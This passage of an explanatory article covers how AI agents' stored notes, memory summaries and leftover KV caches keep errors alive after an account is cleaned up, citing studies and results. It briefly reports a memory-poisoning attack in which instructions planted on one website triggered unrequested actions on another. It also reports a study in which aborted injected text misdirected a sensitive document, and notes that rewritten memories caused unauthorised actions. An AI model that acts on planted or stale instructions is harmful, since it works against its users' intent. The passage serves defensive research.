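| Nothing new | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every task | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Tasks that matched the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the agents and made almost no difference to the third. The researchers think an agent copies a stored example more closely the more it resembles the current task. If the example is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and stores it again. Most of these tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the percentages are dated. The best storage rule also needs correct answers to check against, which nobody has for a session meant to find out what the buttons do.

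Deleting a wrong note may not remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle that they call error reproduction:

1. An agent derives a wrong rule from its experience and stores it.
2. The rule influences what the agent does on a later task.
3. The agent stores a record of that task.
4. It later derives a new rule from the record, and the new rule contains the old error.

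The mistaken note that clicking a settings label only opens a submenu could survive in this way. An agent that relies on the note clicks labels freely and records these clicks as harmless navigation. If the owner deletes the note, the agent can derive it again from those records.

The researchers propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps records of past tasks but discards any rules after one use. They tested it with three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, and it had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type. On the shopping tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 46.3% of the time with Anti-Persistence, 45.3% with stored records, 37.3% with stored rules and 35.3% with both. Stored rules did worse than stored records, but the advantage of Anti-Persistence over stored records is too small to mean much. The researchers also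 found that later rules were associated with earlier ones, which is consistent with agents repeating earlier errors but does not prove it. Discarded rules can still influence later tasks, because the records show what the agent did while following them.

Notes can also gain authority as an agent rewrites them. An exploring agent might record that it turned off overdue-invoice alerts to see what would happen. A summary could shorten this to "overdue-invoice alerts are off", and a later summary could turn it into "the owner keeps these alerts off". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that tested 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, such rewriting kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on its use. Storing a label of each memory's authority with it eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

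The same can happen outside the agent's own memory. Chen and colleagues, whose survey of self-evolving agents draws on 683 papers, note that files, database rows, tickets and reports outlast the session that produced them. A later agent may treat them as settled evidence, or a workflow may import them as trusted templates. For example, if an exploring agent files a test support ticket about a cracked screen, another agent compiling a monthly report could count it as a real complaint. The report would still contain the error after somebody deleted the ticket. Chen and colleagues found much more research on blocking bad information than on repairing what agents had already derived from it.

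Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*. Instructions planted on one website and saved in an agent's memory triggered an unrequested action on another website in up to 32.5% of task pairs.

### Why restoring the account is not enough

Shah and Kathrotia divide what an agent works with into four stores: the context it is reading, the history of the session, its long-term memory and the environment it acts on. Restoring an account repairs only part of the environment. Planarian's description of the restored state helps the agent running at the time, but an agent that starts a week later may have only the saved notes.

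Correct notes can become false when somebody undoes a change. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of facts that changed over time. Once facts had reversed, memories that only accumulated entries led to worse results than no memory, while withdrawing contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, therefore treat the choice of what to remember as part of the rollback. In their system, a language model reviews the run at intervals, or when the agent asks for help. If it decides that the run has gone wrong, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure. It restores the environment and the agent's context to that point, but keeps a separate memory with four parts:

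- the goal of the task
- knowledge about how the environment behaves
- what earlier attempts achieved, recorded as history
- why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions

The memory deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation, which comes from the restored checkpoint. The agent should treat any observation that depended on an action the rollback reversed as historical evidence and check it again.

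The table applies this distinction to notes the repair shop's agent might have saved. In this scenario, the owner has since deleted the duplicate, switched the alerts back on, emptied the cart and cancelled the trial.

| Note from the exploratory session | After the clean-up | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer form requires a postcode | Still true | Keep it |
| Clicking the label changes the alert setting | Still true | Keep it |
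| Petra Lind has two customer records | False | Remove it, or mark it as history |
| Overdue-invoice alerts are off | False | Remove it, or mark it as history |
| Delivery of the cart's contents is free | Depended on the two products | Check again |
| The reports page shows monthly income | May have depended on the trial | Check again |

Yu and colleagues tested the system with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. It had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. They also tested memory and rollback separately with DeepSeek-V3 on the science experiments. The agent succeeded 70.48% of the time with memory alone, 69.37% with rollback alone and 76.75% with both. An ordinary agent with neither succeeded 67.89% of the time.

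These results support restoring the environment and keeping some lessons. They do not show how much sorting the notes contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with an agent that rolled back and kept every note. Sorting is also easier within a single run, because the system has a record of the actions it just reversed. If the repair shop's owner deletes a duplicate by hand, the agent gets no signal that its note about two records is out of date.

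Tracing a later error to a stale note requires a record of what moved between the four stores. Shah and Kathrotia built a logging system for this and tested it on 120 runs with deliberately introduced faults. It identified the step responsible in 98.3% of them, compared with 16.7% for a log of tool calls alone. They chose the kinds of faults the system was designed to record, so it would probably do less well on unplanned errors.

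### Abandoned text in the model's cache

Even after the account and the notes are cleared, traces can remain on the computer that runs the model. A language model turns the text it reads into intermediate numbers, and the software often stores these in a key/value (KV) cache so the model does not have to process the same text again. If an application deletes an abandoned attempt from the conversation but keeps using the old cache, the deleted text still affects the model's output.

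In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether a leftover cache can change an agent's decision. The agent had to send a sensitive document to an approved recipient. It first made an attempt in which it read text naming a different recipient. The application rejected that attempt, removed it from the conversation, and asked the agent to complete the delivery. With the cache from before the removal, the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained that recipient's name. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the remaining conversation, the agent never did so.

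The 63 cases are every combination of seven openly available models, three ways for the text to reach the agent (a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user message) and three strengths of wording. They are not a sample of real use, so the result does not mean that 40% of abandoned attempts affect later decisions. Two models chose the wrong recipient in all nine of their cases, one did so in six, another in one, and three never did.

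The text changed the decision in 7 of 21 cases when it merely stated a recipient, compared with 10 of 21 when it was worded as a direct command. To check that the deleted content was responsible, the researchers replaced the wrong recipient's name in the cache with neutral text of the same length, and all 25 errors disappeared. Telling the model to distrust rejected content was less effective, reducing the errors among five of the models from 25 of 45 cases to 14.

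The problem arises only when a session keeps its cache after the application has deleted part of the conversation. Some systems are unaffected because they reuse cached values only for text in the current request. The researchers could not determine how commercial services with hidden caches behave. Starting a new session without the old cache would also avoid the problem, so the problem matters most when an agent explores an account and then carries out its task in the same session.

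### The cost of wiping everything

Starting every session with an empty memory would keep stale notes from misleading an agent, but it would also remove useful ones. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) tested an agent that saves procedures from earlier tasks, and found 14 reasoning errors among its failed tasks with these procedures, compared with 22 without them. Adding more saved experiences helped at first, then the benefit levelled off. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent also improved from 40.53% to 50.94% when it stored only correct work.

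These benefits come from agents' notes on how to do tasks, so an owner can often keep the notes and delete stray drafts and duplicate customer records from the account. Some leftovers in the account may also be useful, such as a message template or a saved report layout, and only the owner can decide whether to keep them.

Wiping the notes can also lead to new leftovers. An agent that no longer knows the customer form requires a postcode may have to submit the form to find out. If the platform accepts the submission, the account has another stray record.
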